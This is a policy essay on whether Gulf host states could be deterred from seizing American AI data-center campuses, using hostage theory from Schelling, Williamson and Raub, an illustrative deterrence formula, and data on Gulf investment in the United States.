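# Mutual economic hostages as a deterrent to the seizure of AI campuses abroad

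## Why would a partner state not simply take the AI campus it hosts?

An AI campus is a site with its own power supply and one or more large data centers filled with AI chips. Since 2025, American companies have been building very large campuses in partner states, especially the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The host state controls the courts, the police and the roads around the site, so the companies could do little to stop it from taking the campus by force or decree.

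The usual argument is that a host would lose more than it gained by seizing the campus. It would gain buildings, power plants and chips. But it would risk its investments in the United States, which Washington could freeze, and its access to the new chips it hopes to buy, which for now only American companies can supply in quantity. It might also lose American military protection. Each of these is an economic hostage, meaning something one party values and another can take away if the first breaks its word. Because the Americans have also left costly machines in the host country, the two sides hold mutual hostages.

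Deterrence requires the host to expect to lose more from seizing the campus than it would gain (the deterrence condition). A penalty that the host thinks Washington would never impose adds almost nothing to the expected loss. The gain needs the same scrutiny, starting with what the host could seize.

### The deals of May 2025

President Donald Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, as his administration was scrapping the AI diffusion rule, a framework from the last weeks of the Biden presidency that would have capped chip exports to most countries. On May 15, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build it on ten square miles of land and operate it with several American companies, and only American hyperscalers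 (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers could use its computing power. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The same report puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion. That project, called Stargate UAE, has OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

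The chip numbers came from press reports, not the announcement. According to the summary in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, the UAE could import the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers on the campus. The full site might eventually house 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five years of that quota. The world's largest AI cluster at the time had about 200,000 high-end chips.

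The UAE would have G42's fifth of the chips without breaking any promise. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) judged that Gulf companies with more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents after two years would be on track to build data centers of the size that the leading AI developers use. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip, and they rated a newer one, the GB200, at about 2.5 H100s. If G42's 100,000 chips a year were of that class, its share would come to 500,000 H100-equivalents in two years. The UAE would therefore have a serious AI capability even if it kept its word, and a seizure would add only the American four-fifths.

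Saudi Arabia's plans were smaller and less definite. Just Security put them at around 1 gigawatt, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips, as part of a $600 billion economic package. The buyer is Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) divided the gigawatt into up to 500 megawatts of equipment from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and the same amount from Nvidia over five years. Amazon and Humain announced a separate "AI Zone" worth more than $5 billion.

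Washington wanted commitments in return, and the UAE agreed to invest in American data centers and align its security rules with American ones, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, on terms that the legal affairs site Lawfare called unclear.

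### What stands there at the end of 2026

Chips moved far more slowly than the announcements suggested, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes. The Commerce Department did not approve a sizeable export of Nvidia's Blackwell chips until November 2025, when it cleared enough for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. By July 2026, when a new export rule lifted most controls on the UAE, G42 had received a "first batch" of undisclosed size.

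Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on December 8, 2026, that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were complete. This is 4% of the planned capacity. The buildings are not yet in service because the site is only now entering its commissioning phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Four people told Reuters that Emirati officials are revising the plans after Iranian strikes on data centers in the region, and will probably spread the project over several sites rather than build a single campus. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Zanon (2026) estimated in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the project at full capacity could draw as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand.

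In Saudi Arabia, a system of AMD chips and Cisco networking equipment is already serving Humain's customers, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*. Most of the country's other AI infrastructure is at an earlier stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that Humain and the developer DataVolt have broken ground on 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, and expect to open that part in 2028. A 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh was still out to tender in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain and Infra signed $667 million of financing deals in November, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain has also expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts,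 of which an unnamed American customer will take 50, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

The AI chips already installed in a host's territory are still few compared with the new chips the host expects in future years. A host that seized a campus this winter would therefore gain very little and might lose a great deal. This is reassuring for now, but it is weak evidence about the early 2030s, when the proportions could be quite different.

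### Who owns what

A state can seize only what somebody else owns or controls, and in the Gulf projects it is often hard to establish who owns or controls what. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews the public record on four of them. Their status in October 2025 was as follows.

| Project | Land and buildings | Chips | Cloud and AI models |
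|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 provides the land and money and reportedly owns the site | Division between G42 and American companies not public | OpenAI, Oracle and others expected to operate them |
| Microsoft in G42 data centers (UAE) | G42 | In an enclave that Microsoft operates under American export licenses | Microsoft runs the cloud |
| Amazon–Humain AI Zone (Saudi Arabia) | Not public | Amazon's own servers | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain builds and runs Saudi models |
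| Nvidia–Humain "AI factories" (Saudi Arabia) | Humain | Humain | Humain |

In the Nvidia–Humain case, the Saudi state has nothing to seize because it already owns the company that is to own the chips, though it could break a license condition. In the Amazon zone, by contrast, it could seize American servers that are under American operation on Saudi soil.

Stargate UAE is the awkward case, and also the biggest. A 2025 Just Security article warned of an arrangement in which G42 owns the whole cluster and American companies have exclusive rights to rent their portions. If G42 then locked out its tenants, it would break a contract without taking anyone's property. That difference matters legally, but it matters much less to the balance of gains and losses, because either way the tenants lose the computing power and the host gets it. However, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42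 will become an American company with mostly American investors, which would make far more of the campus American property, at least on paper.

Microsoft has the best legal protection of the group. Its agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, out of reach of the Emirati courts. Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE or for either Saudi project. Even with these terms, Microsoft would probably recover money rather than the machines.

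### What counts as a seizure

In this debate, seizure means the host taking physical or operational control of a campus, or of chips in it, against the owner's will. The host could do this by sending soldiers to the site, by decreeing nationalization with compensation, or by putting state managers in charge of operations while leaving ownership unchanged. A host that seized the chips would not necessarily get the AI models on them. A model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, fit into a few terabytes, and operators can keep them in secure enclaves, as Patel and colleagues recommended for the Gulf sites.

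Most of the early argument over the Gulf deals concerned diversion, the quiet movement of chips to China or their rental to Chinese users. People who divert chips hope to go unnoticed, so the remedy is inspection, down to counting the servers. The seizure of a gigawatt campus would be obvious, and Washington would know at once who had done it. A threat of punishment should therefore work better against seizure than against diversion.

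Pressure on the operator is harder to separate from seizure. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) points out that host governments may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it runs a site. A company under such an order still runs the campus and can still shut it down or leave if it accepts the losses. Once the host removes that choice, it has operational control, and the pressure has become a seizure. A host that wanted more computing power would have good reason to stop just short of that point. Chavez describes a related danger called drift, in which an operator adds a few thousand chips, then more cooling, then another building, until the site is far larger than the one American officials reviewed. No single step is large enough to prompt a new review. Threats of retaliation work badly against this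 kind of conduct because no single event would clearly justify retaliating.

The definition also excludes attacks by a third state. Iran damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, and no amount of Emirati money in New York could have deterred it.

### Who has argued what

The plainest published warning comes from a 2025 Just Security article. It says the Gulf states could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers, "or even try to seize control of the chips" if they decided that Washington was not keeping its side of the bargain, or if AI became so strategically important that they felt they had to control more of it. The article mentions seizure only in passing and doesn't estimate how likely it is. The second condition is a problem for deterrence based on economic hostages, because the campus would be worth more to the host state while the penalties for seizing it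 might not have increased.

Supporters of the deals have identified most of the reasons a partner state might not seize a campus, usually while discussing China. Patel and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the agreements bind Abu Dhabi and Riyadh more closely to American technology, and that the UAE is "already woven into the U.S. security fabric": it hosts American bases, and its sovereign fund Mubadala owned 82% of GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that supplies the Pentagon. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, which supports the deals with conditions, stresses that only the United States can provide advanced chips at scale and proposes using that position to extract concessions. In January 2026 the New Lines Institute argued for closer cooperation with the UAE, with safeguards against the diversion of chips. These writers cite money, chips and protection to show that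 the Gulf states will side with Washington against Beijing, but a state can be firmly aligned with the United States and still want to run the data centers on its own territory.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy come closest to arguing that a seizure would defeat itself. They write that AI chips last only three to five years before they need replacing, so the threat to cut off future export licenses is Washington's strongest tool for making a host comply. On this reasoning, a seized campus would steadily lose its value. They add that nationalizing data centers and pooling their chips "would not be straightforward," though they do not explain why. The argument is good, but it covers only chips and is mainly about compliance with security terms rather than seizure. They are also skeptical of the headline investment figures, which they call "flimsier than they appear." The full case would weigh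 all three losses against the value of a seized campus, and in the published debate it is mostly implied rather than argued.

Some analysts question how much influence the United States would keep over AI hardware abroad. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organization RAND, asked in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* how much control anyone has over chips "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert." Chavez argued in October 2025 that without clear legal arrangements, the host's sovereignty over physical assets may override American influence, whatever the parties first intended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) left open whether spreading American technology would bind its foreign users to the United States at all.

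Brookings went further in August 2026, warning that if a large part of the American AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, host states could gain "structural leverage" over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute, and that the cost of relocation would make this leverage hard to undo. Chavez had already described a similar risk from investment, since Gulf capital helps fund American AI companies and might draw them toward Emirati and Saudi priorities. Both points complicate the hostage argument. Washington can freeze a Gulf investment in an American AI company, but the company would also suffer from losing its investor and might lobby hard against the freeze.

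## How can a hostage make a promise believable?

A government that wants an American company to build a campus will promise not to seize it. The promise alone is worth little, because the company cannot easily sue a government that breaks its word, least of all in that government's own courts. Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because nobody would lend money to a company they could not sue. People can rely on a promise if they can punish whoever breaks it. A state that is mostly immune from lawsuits has to expose itself to punishment in some other way, and giving a hostage is one of the oldest ways to do so.

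### Schelling and the exchange of hostages

Schelling thought that modern students of diplomacy relied too much on trust and good faith. Where these are missing and no court can enforce a contract, he suggested taking advice from ancient despots and the criminal underworld. Rulers once exchanged hostages to secure their agreements, and drank wine from the same glass to show that neither had poisoned it.

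One of Schelling's examples is a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can promise to keep quiet, but once he is free he has reason to talk. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something he could be blackmailed over, or to commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then let him go, because the victim would be hurt by breaking his promise. Similarly, a host state benefits from having its money at risk in the United States if that makes Americans more willing to send it chips.

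The holder does not need to possess the hostage. Schelling described the nuclear "balance of terror" as an exchange of hostages on a massive scale, since each side could kill the other's population without moving anybody. In the Gulf case, some hostages are already in American hands, such as Emirati money invested in New York. Others are things the host doesn't have yet, such as next year's chips, which Washington can stop American companies from delivering.

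### Williamson's buyer and supplier

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Williamson applied the idea to ordinary business. He asked why a supplier would pay for equipment useful to only one customer when that customer might cancel the order. He developed the idea further in his book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

Some invented numbers help illustrate his model. Suppose a supplier can spend $10 on a tool that is useful only for one customer's order, after which making the product costs $30. The customer doesn't yet know what the product will be worth to it. Any value from zero to $100 is equally likely, and the customer can cancel once it finds out. The supplier has to charge $50 to break even. At that price the customer cancels half the time, so the supplier earns its $20 margin only half the time, an average of $10, which just pays for the tool. Some of these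 cancellations are wasteful. A customer that values the product at $45 will not pay $50 for it, even though it costs only $30 to make.

Now suppose the customer posts a $10 hostage that the supplier keeps if the customer cancels. The supplier can cut its price to $40 and still break even. The customer now buys whenever the product is worth more than $30, because canceling would cost it $10. Its average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50, so nobody has to force it to post the hostage.

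The American company in the Gulf is in roughly the supplier's position. It spends its money first and then depends on how the host behaves. Political scientists call this loss of bargaining power the obsolescing bargain. The parallel is loose, because a campus owner worries about losing the equipment itself rather than about the canceled orders that concerned Williamson.

In this example the hostage, like cash, is worth as much to the supplier as to the customer. Williamson's basic model works best in this case, because the cash compensates the supplier for the wasted tool. But a supplier who can keep the cash might look for an excuse to do so. It might do the work so grudgingly that the customer cancels, or claim to have bought a $10 tool when it had bought a $4 one. Williamson answers this problem with a joke about a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. The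 king should send the ugly one, because he would suffer just as much from losing her, but the holder would have less reason to invent a breach and keep her. When the giver does not trust the holder, the safer hostage is therefore one that is dear to the giver and of little use to the holder. But such a hostage is poor compensation if the giver does break his word.

A freeze on Gulf assets fits this description fairly well. Washington could stop a Gulf fund from selling its shares but would not own them, so it would gain little from inventing a pretext for a freeze. Confiscation would raise money to compensate the campus's owners, but it would also give Gulf investors more reason to fear a dishonest government.

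The campus is the opposite kind of hostage, because the host would find American-owned chips on its land extremely useful. By Williamson's reasoning, the host is more tempted than the other side to claim that the deal has been broken. It would not have trouble finding a pretext, since Washington has been slow to approve chip exports.

Williamson also described how two companies can protect each other without handing anything over. Each invests in capacity that it needs only because the other buys from it, and each keeps its own equipment. If either ends the relationship, both are left with capacity they cannot easily use. He used this to explain why rival oil companies supply each other with fuel under long-term agreements. The arrangement is safer than exchanging hostages because neither company can take the other's assets. Mutual hostages in the Gulf lack this protection because the American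 half of the investment is on the host's territory.

### A precedent from Chinese factories

Three economists, Dooley, Garber and Folkerts-Landau, have used very similar reasoning to explain why poorer countries lend so much to the United States. Foreign companies owned factories in China, and their governments could not recover the factories if China took them. In *Rebalancing the Global Economy*, the economists argue that China's dollar reserves served as collateral. China had sent goods to the United States and accepted American debt in return. If China broke its side of the bargain, the United States could keep the goods and refuse to pay the debt. The economists calculated that private investors would have required 90% of China's reserves in 2006 as collateral for the foreign direct investment there, and 98% of reserves in other emerging markets.

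These figures show that the reserves were large enough to deter China from seizing the factories, but not that they did so. China had other reasons to leave the factories alone, since it relied on exports and foreign know-how.

Dooley and colleagues also doubt that the threat of losing future trade would make poor countries repay more than trivial amounts of debt, so they turned to collateral. If they are right, Gulf money already in the United States should deter a seizure better than the threat of losing future chips. But a country that loses one trading partner can often find another, while replacing a supplier of advanced AI chips is much harder, so their doubt applies less to chips than to trade in general.

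### What a hostage needs in order to deter

A hostage deters only if all of these are true:

- The giver values it.
- The giver cannot withdraw it in time.
- The giver expects to lose it only if it breaks its word.
- The giver believes that the holder will act.

Schelling imagined a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court but cannot convince the enemy that he likes her. The holder can't see into the giver's mind, and the giver may have reason to pretend. In 1152 the English baron John Marshal gave his young son William to King Stephen as security for a truce, and then broke the truce. When Stephen threatened to hang the boy, John reportedly replied that he could make more and better sons. Friedman recounts in *The Hostage Problem* that Stephen did not kill William. The hostage may have failed to bind John because he cared little for his son, or because he loved him but guessed that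 Stephen was too soft to kill a child, and nobody at the time could have been sure which.

To show how a hostage might be impossible to withdraw, Schelling proposed, not very seriously, that every American five-year-old attend kindergarten in Russia. Each new class would arrive before the old one left, so the United States would never have a safe day to attack. Investments are much easier to withdraw. A fund can sell Treasury bills in a day, though it might need months to sell a stake in a private company. A host planning a seizure would want to sell first, and large sudden sales might reveal the plan. A pledge to invest is not a hostage until the money arrives, so most of the UAE's promised $1.4 trillion does not count yet.

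The giver must also believe that it can keep the hostage safe by behaving well. When governments try to make their threats more severe and believable, they often make it harder to believe that they will hold back if the target complies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). In Schelling's example, a relentless manhunt will not make spies turn themselves in unless the government also promises them immunity. If Gulf rulers came to think that Washington might freeze their money over oil prices or their ties with China, they would have less reason to leave the campus alone and a good reason to move the money elsewhere.

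The hardest condition to meet is often making the other side believe that the holder will act. Once a threat has failed to prevent something, carrying it out may only add to the damage. Schelling observed that cutting off foreign aid entirely would be so painful for both sides that the recipient may not take the threat seriously. He recommended a small cut for each small misuse of funds, because the donor could bear to make it and the recipient would soon learn to expect it. He also warned against vague limits, because both sides will want to agree that nobody has crossed them. This is a danger with gradual pressure on operators that stops just short of seizure.

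A threat works if the other side believes it and would rather comply than suffer the punishment. Schelling rejected the idea that the punishment must also hurt the other side more than it hurts the side making the threat. The harm to the United States from punishing a host therefore matters only because it makes the threat harder to believe.

### The deterrence condition

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of the research on hostages, gives the basic rule as an inequality. A hostage is binding if it is worth more to the giver than the giver would gain by breaking trust. In Raub's simplest game, anyone who breaks trust loses the hostage automatically. A host that seized a campus would lose nothing automatically, because officials in Washington would first have to decide to act. Each possible loss therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that they would impose it.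 The threat deters seizure if

G < pA·A + pC·C + pS·S

where G is the host's gain from seizure, and A, C and S are its losses of assets in the United States, future chips and American security protection. Each p is the chance, as the host sees it, that Washington would impose that loss. G includes only what the host would gain beyond its share under the existing deal, which for the UAE means the American four-fifths of the chips.

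The figures in this example are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Loss | Size ($ billion) | Chance that Washington imposes it | Expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets (A) | 150 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Chips (C) | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |
| Security (S) | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Total | | | 82 |

A host that expected to gain $70 billion would leave this campus alone. If it stopped believing in the asset freeze, its expected loss would fall to $52 billion and it would be better off seizing the campus. With the other figures unchanged, it would be deterred as long as it put the chance of a freeze above 12%.

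Losing the chips is the smallest loss in the table but contributes the most to deterrence, because the host is fairly sure it would happen. American abandonment is the largest loss but contributes the least, because the host doubts that the Americans would go through with it. Total Gulf investment in the United States is therefore a poor measure of deterrence without an estimate of the chance of a freeze. The arithmetic also fits Schelling's advice about small punishments. If the host put the chance of a $50 billion freeze at 60%, that threat would add $30 billion to its expected loss, as much as the less believable threat to freeze all $150 billion.

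The formula needs a correction for the assurance dilemma. Suppose the host thinks there is a 5% chance that Washington will freeze its assets even without a seizure. A seizure then raises the chance of a freeze by only 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%. The freeze adds $22.5 billion to the expected loss instead of $30 billion, which reduces the total to $74.5 billion. Each time Washington froze a friendly state's assets for some other reason, it would weaken this deterrent a little, even if it also convinced other governments that it was willing to act.

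Raub describes another use of hostages, which the inequality leaves out. They can reveal the giver's intentions. A host that planned to take the campus would be reluctant to lock up money in American factories, so willingness to do so is some evidence of good faith. The evidence is stronger if the investment is a poor one on its own merits. Gulf funds buy American assets mainly because they expect good returns, and a host with bad intentions might buy the same assets for a few years. An investment can still work as a hostage even if nobody meant it as one. In Raub's example, an employee who buys a house near the office makes it more expensive to quit for a distant job, whatever the reason for the purchase.

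### What is missing from the formula

The formula treats the host as one person who wants to maximize the country's wealth, but a ruler and a few relatives and advisers would make the decision. Some of them could gain personally from a seizure while the country bore the losses. Sheikh Tahnoun, for example, has a private interest through his control of G42. A ruler who thought that AI had become necessary for his family's survival in power might accept almost any financial loss. *Punishing the Prince*, a book on relations between states, argues that penalties aimed at individual leaders instead of whole nations encourage cooperation and leave room for better relations later, though much depends on how easily citizens can remove a leader. Gulf citizens cannot vote their rulers out, so a freeze that hurt the country might never drive a ruler from power. But the ruling families have a great deal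 of money abroad, which a freeze could reach directly.

Rulers also make mistakes, so a penalty that Washington fully intends to impose can fail to prevent a seizure because the host has misread Washington. Schelling listed several kinds of irrationality, including faulty calculation, failures of communication, and decisions by groups whose members want different things. Suppose that in the invented example the real chance of a freeze is 40% but the host puts it at 2%. The host would seize the campus, expecting to gain $70 billion and lose $55 billion, for a net gain of $15 billion. The true expected loss would be $112 billion, so on average the host would end up $42 billion worse off, and the Americans would have lost the campus.

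Adding up the three losses can also count some of the damage twice. A seized campus would lose value faster without new chips. An analyst who lowers G for this reason and then counts the same decline under C overstates the strength of deterrence. The value of one loss may also depend on another, since a host that had lost American protection and was under missile attack would get less use out of new chips.

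The penalties would probably also be imposed together, since a president angry enough to withdraw American protection would surely freeze the money and stop the chips too. This does not change the average loss, but it makes the largest loss more likely. In the example, the host could lose anything from nothing to $390 billion. A cautious ruler might decide against seizing the campus even if seizure looked profitable on average, while a desperate one might go ahead despite poor odds.

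Finally, the formula includes only the losses that Washington would impose, but other investors would also see the seizure. Raub notes that when people can exchange information about a partner's past behavior, someone who cheats one of them may lose the cooperation of the rest. Without any order from Washington, European and Asian companies could cancel projects in the host country or demand much better terms. For a state like the UAE, which earns much of its income as a safe place for foreign business, this loss could be large and fairly certain. It would be smaller if other companies saw AI chips as a special case and believed that their hotels and ports were still safe.

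## How much Gulf money in the United States could be held hostage?

Since early 2025, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have promised to put more than $3 trillion into the American economy. Most of that money has not arrived, and the US government can freeze only the assets these countries already own in the United States.

Pledges give leverage to the host instead. A Gulf ruler can slow or cancel a promised investment if Washington displeases him, and a president who punished the host might lose factories he had already announced. In the deterrence condition, an unspent pledge may even lower pA, the chance that Washington would freeze the assets the host already has in the United States. Leverage shifts to Washington as the money arrives, because the host can no longer withhold it and Washington can freeze it.

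### The pledges

| State | Pledge | Announced | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | $1.4 trillion over ten years | March 2025 | More than $100 billion of investment and trade deals announced in the year to May 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | $600 billion, later raised to nearly $1 trillion | May and November 2025 | Deals and memoranda worth about $557 billion announced in November 2025 |
| Qatar | $1.2 trillion | May 2025 | $13 million of net direct investment in 2025 |

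The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion after Sheikh Tahnoon met Trump in the Oval Office, according to the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025). The first deals it listed included a partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and others that aimed to raise up to $100 billion for data centers and power, though not all of that was Emirati money. Reuters' *UAE announces $1.4 trillion investment plan after meeting with US officials* (2025) reported that the White House did not explain how the investments would reach $1.4 trillion.

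To keep this promise, the UAE would have to invest $140 billion a year. *Disappearing Gulf Capital*, an article by Patterson for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate that seven of the largest Gulf funds invested a total of $119 billion worldwide in 2025. The UAE would have to exceed that total every year in the United States alone, although its state companies and private investors could contribute too.

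Some of the $1.4 trillion pledge may not be new money. The Circuit's *UAE expands U.S. investments amid disruptions from Iran war* (2026) described it as "planned and existing investments." At a New York forum in November 2026, the UAE highlighted $1 trillion of investments in the United States (Fitzgerald, 2026, *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum*). If both descriptions are right, only $400 billion of the pledge would be new.

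It is hard to tell how much the UAE has invested in the United States so far. The US-UAE Business Council counted $100 billion, but that figure includes purchases from American companies as well as investments (as reported in The National, 2026). In October 2026, Emirati ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba wrote that his country had spent and invested hundreds of billions of dollars and was ahead of its first-year targets. He did not disclose the targets, and the projects he listed did not show how he reached his total, according to EconoTimes (2026).

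The Saudi pledge includes a $142 billion arms package, according to DW's *No more big spenders* (2026). Arms purchases leave the kingdom with weapons at home rather than assets that Washington could freeze. The kingdom raised its pledge to nearly $1 trillion when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership*. The $557 billion of deals in Arab News' *The full list of Saudi-US deals clinched in Washington* (2025) includes memoranda of understanding, which are usually not binding.

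The gap is widest for Qatar. SelectUSA (2026), a Commerce Department program that promotes foreign investment, puts Qatari direct investment in the United States at $4.0 billion at the end of 2025. That is slightly down from a year earlier and a third of one percent of what Qatar promised. Direct investment generally means owning at least 10% of a business. It leaves out smaller shareholdings and orders for American goods, so Qatar may have done more to meet its pledge than this figure suggests. Rachel Ziemba, who runs a political risk advisory firm, said at least some of the pledges to Trump "were more signals of intent," according to DW.

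### What Gulf investors own now

The sovereign wealth funds of the six Gulf monarchies hold roughly $6 trillion, about $2 trillion of it in the United States, according to an estimate in Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?*. The U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026) lists holdings that add up to only about $1.3 trillion for the six countries at the end of June 2025. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had most of it, as broken down below (U.S. Treasury, 2026). Qatar had another $82 billion, Oman $20 billion and Bahrain $5 billion.

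| $ billion, June 2025 | Kuwait | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and fund interests | 377 | 215 | 231 |
| Long-term Treasury bonds | 57 | 103 | 38 |
| Other long-term debt | 50 | 15 | 6 |
| Short-term debt | 11 | 27 | 59 |
| Total (rounded) | 495 | 361 | 333 |

For deterring the seizure of a campus in Abu Dhabi, the relevant figure is the UAE's $333 billion plus whatever it owns outside the survey, rather than the Gulf total. More than a third of that total belongs to Kuwait, which is not one of the two main hosts, and the Emirati government would not give up a campus to protect Kuwaiti money. The survey also counts the holdings of private residents, such as a Dubai trader's Apple shares, together with the state's.

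Even so, the sum is large compared with the campus. If all five gigawatts cost as much as the first, the whole site would cost $150 billion, less than half of the UAE's American securities. But the computing power might be worth far more to the host than it cost to build. The value of an asset is also only an upper limit on the harm from a freeze, because the owner would still own it and might get it back after a few years.

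### The trillion-dollar claim

In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (July 2026), the Commerce Department cited the scale of Emirati foreign direct investment in the United States as one reason for loosening export controls on the UAE. The department put that investment at more than $1 trillion.

The rule's figure cannot be right if the words have their usual meaning. *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026), from the Commerce Department's own Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts direct investment in the United States from the entire world at $5.86 trillion at the end of 2025. The rule's figure would give the UAE more than a sixth of that total. In a 2026 statement on Zawya, a business news site, the UAE's own Ministry of Investment put Emirati investment stock in the United States at more than $35 billion. Adding the $333 billion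 of securities, most of which are not direct investment, brings the total to about $370 billion.

The figure may have come from Emirati publicity. UAE USA United's *Celebrating the UAE-US partnership*, a page on a promotional website, describes a "$1 trillion economic relationship" made up of investments and "significant purchases of products and services." An official who used that number would have counted purchases that Emiratis took home. Officials may instead have counted Emirati assets of every kind, including those held through other countries. That total might be much higher than $370 billion, but it would not be direct investment.

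The ministry's figure has problems too. The UAE values its energy investments in the United States alone at $70 billion, twice the ministry's figure for all UAE investment there, perhaps because the UAE counts the full value of projects in which it owns only a share. The evidence supports only a broad range, from a few hundred billion dollars to perhaps a trillion, and official data support only the lower end. Using $1 trillion instead of $370 billion in the deterrence condition would nearly triple the expected loss from a freeze.

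### How quickly could the owners get out?

Treasury securities are the easiest holdings to move before a seizure. In March 2026, short-term Treasuries made up $65.5 billion of the UAE's $114 billion in Treasuries, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, UAE cut US Treasury holdings in March*. They mature within a year, so the owner can stop buying new ones and collect the cash, which attracts less attention than a sale. But the cash is still in dollars, and Washington might be able to reach it until the owner exchanges it for something else.

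Listed shares take a little longer. A fund can sell a small position in minutes, but it would spread the sale of tens of billions of dollars in shares over weeks or months to avoid driving down the price. The Treasury survey doesn't show how much of the UAE's $231 billion in shares would be this easy to sell, because the category also includes interests in hedge funds and limited partnerships.

Money in private funds is harder to withdraw. Investors typically commit it for years, and to leave early they have to find a buyer for their stake, often at a discount. Gulf funds have bought more private equity, real estate and infrastructure over the past 20 years, and Arab Center Washington DC concludes that they could not sell these quickly without relatively large losses. Patterson says the region's central banks have kept to Treasury bonds and other liquid assets. With a few weeks' warning,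 a central bank could therefore withdraw a larger share of its money before a freeze than a sovereign fund could.

Large stakes in single companies take even longer to sell, because few buyers could take them over. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund spent nearly $29 billion on the video game company Electronic Arts. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has backed OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and it joined a group led by BlackRock that bought Aligned Data Centers in a $40 billion deal, according to Semafor.

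Gulf owners can sell their stakes in physical plants, but they cannot move the plants out of the United States. Abu Dhabi's XRG has a stake in a gas export terminal in Texas, and Mubadala Energy has invested in a $21.5 billion one in Louisiana, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives*. Emirates Global Aluminium also plans to build a smelter in Oklahoma with an American partner. The smelter would make an excellent hostage once built, but most of the investment is still only pledged.

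The strength of the deterrent therefore depends on how long the host has been planning. If Emirati rulers decided to take the campus during a sudden crisis, nearly all of their American assets would still be within the US government's reach. If they planned for a year, they could get rid of about $100 billion in debt securities and many of their listed shares, leaving their private funds, company stakes and plants as most of the deterrent.

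### What third-country custody hides

The Treasury survey assigns each holding to the country that the American custodian has on record, which is not always the owner's. In the Treasury's example, a German buys an American security and keeps it at a Swiss bank, which holds it through an American bank. The American bank knows only that its customer is Swiss, so the survey counts the security as Swiss-owned.

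Gulf funds can do the same. The survey attributes $3.2 trillion to the Cayman Islands, $2.6 trillion to Luxembourg and $1.2 trillion to Belgium, and an unknown part of this belongs to Gulf investors. The accounts can also make a country look much richer than it is. El Salvador's holdings rose from $2 billion to $90 billion in one year, an increase unlikely to have come from its own savings. The U.S. Treasury's *Preliminary Report on Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities at End-June 2025* (2026) adds that securities that foreign private fund managers handle for clients in other countries are also recorded under the wrong country.

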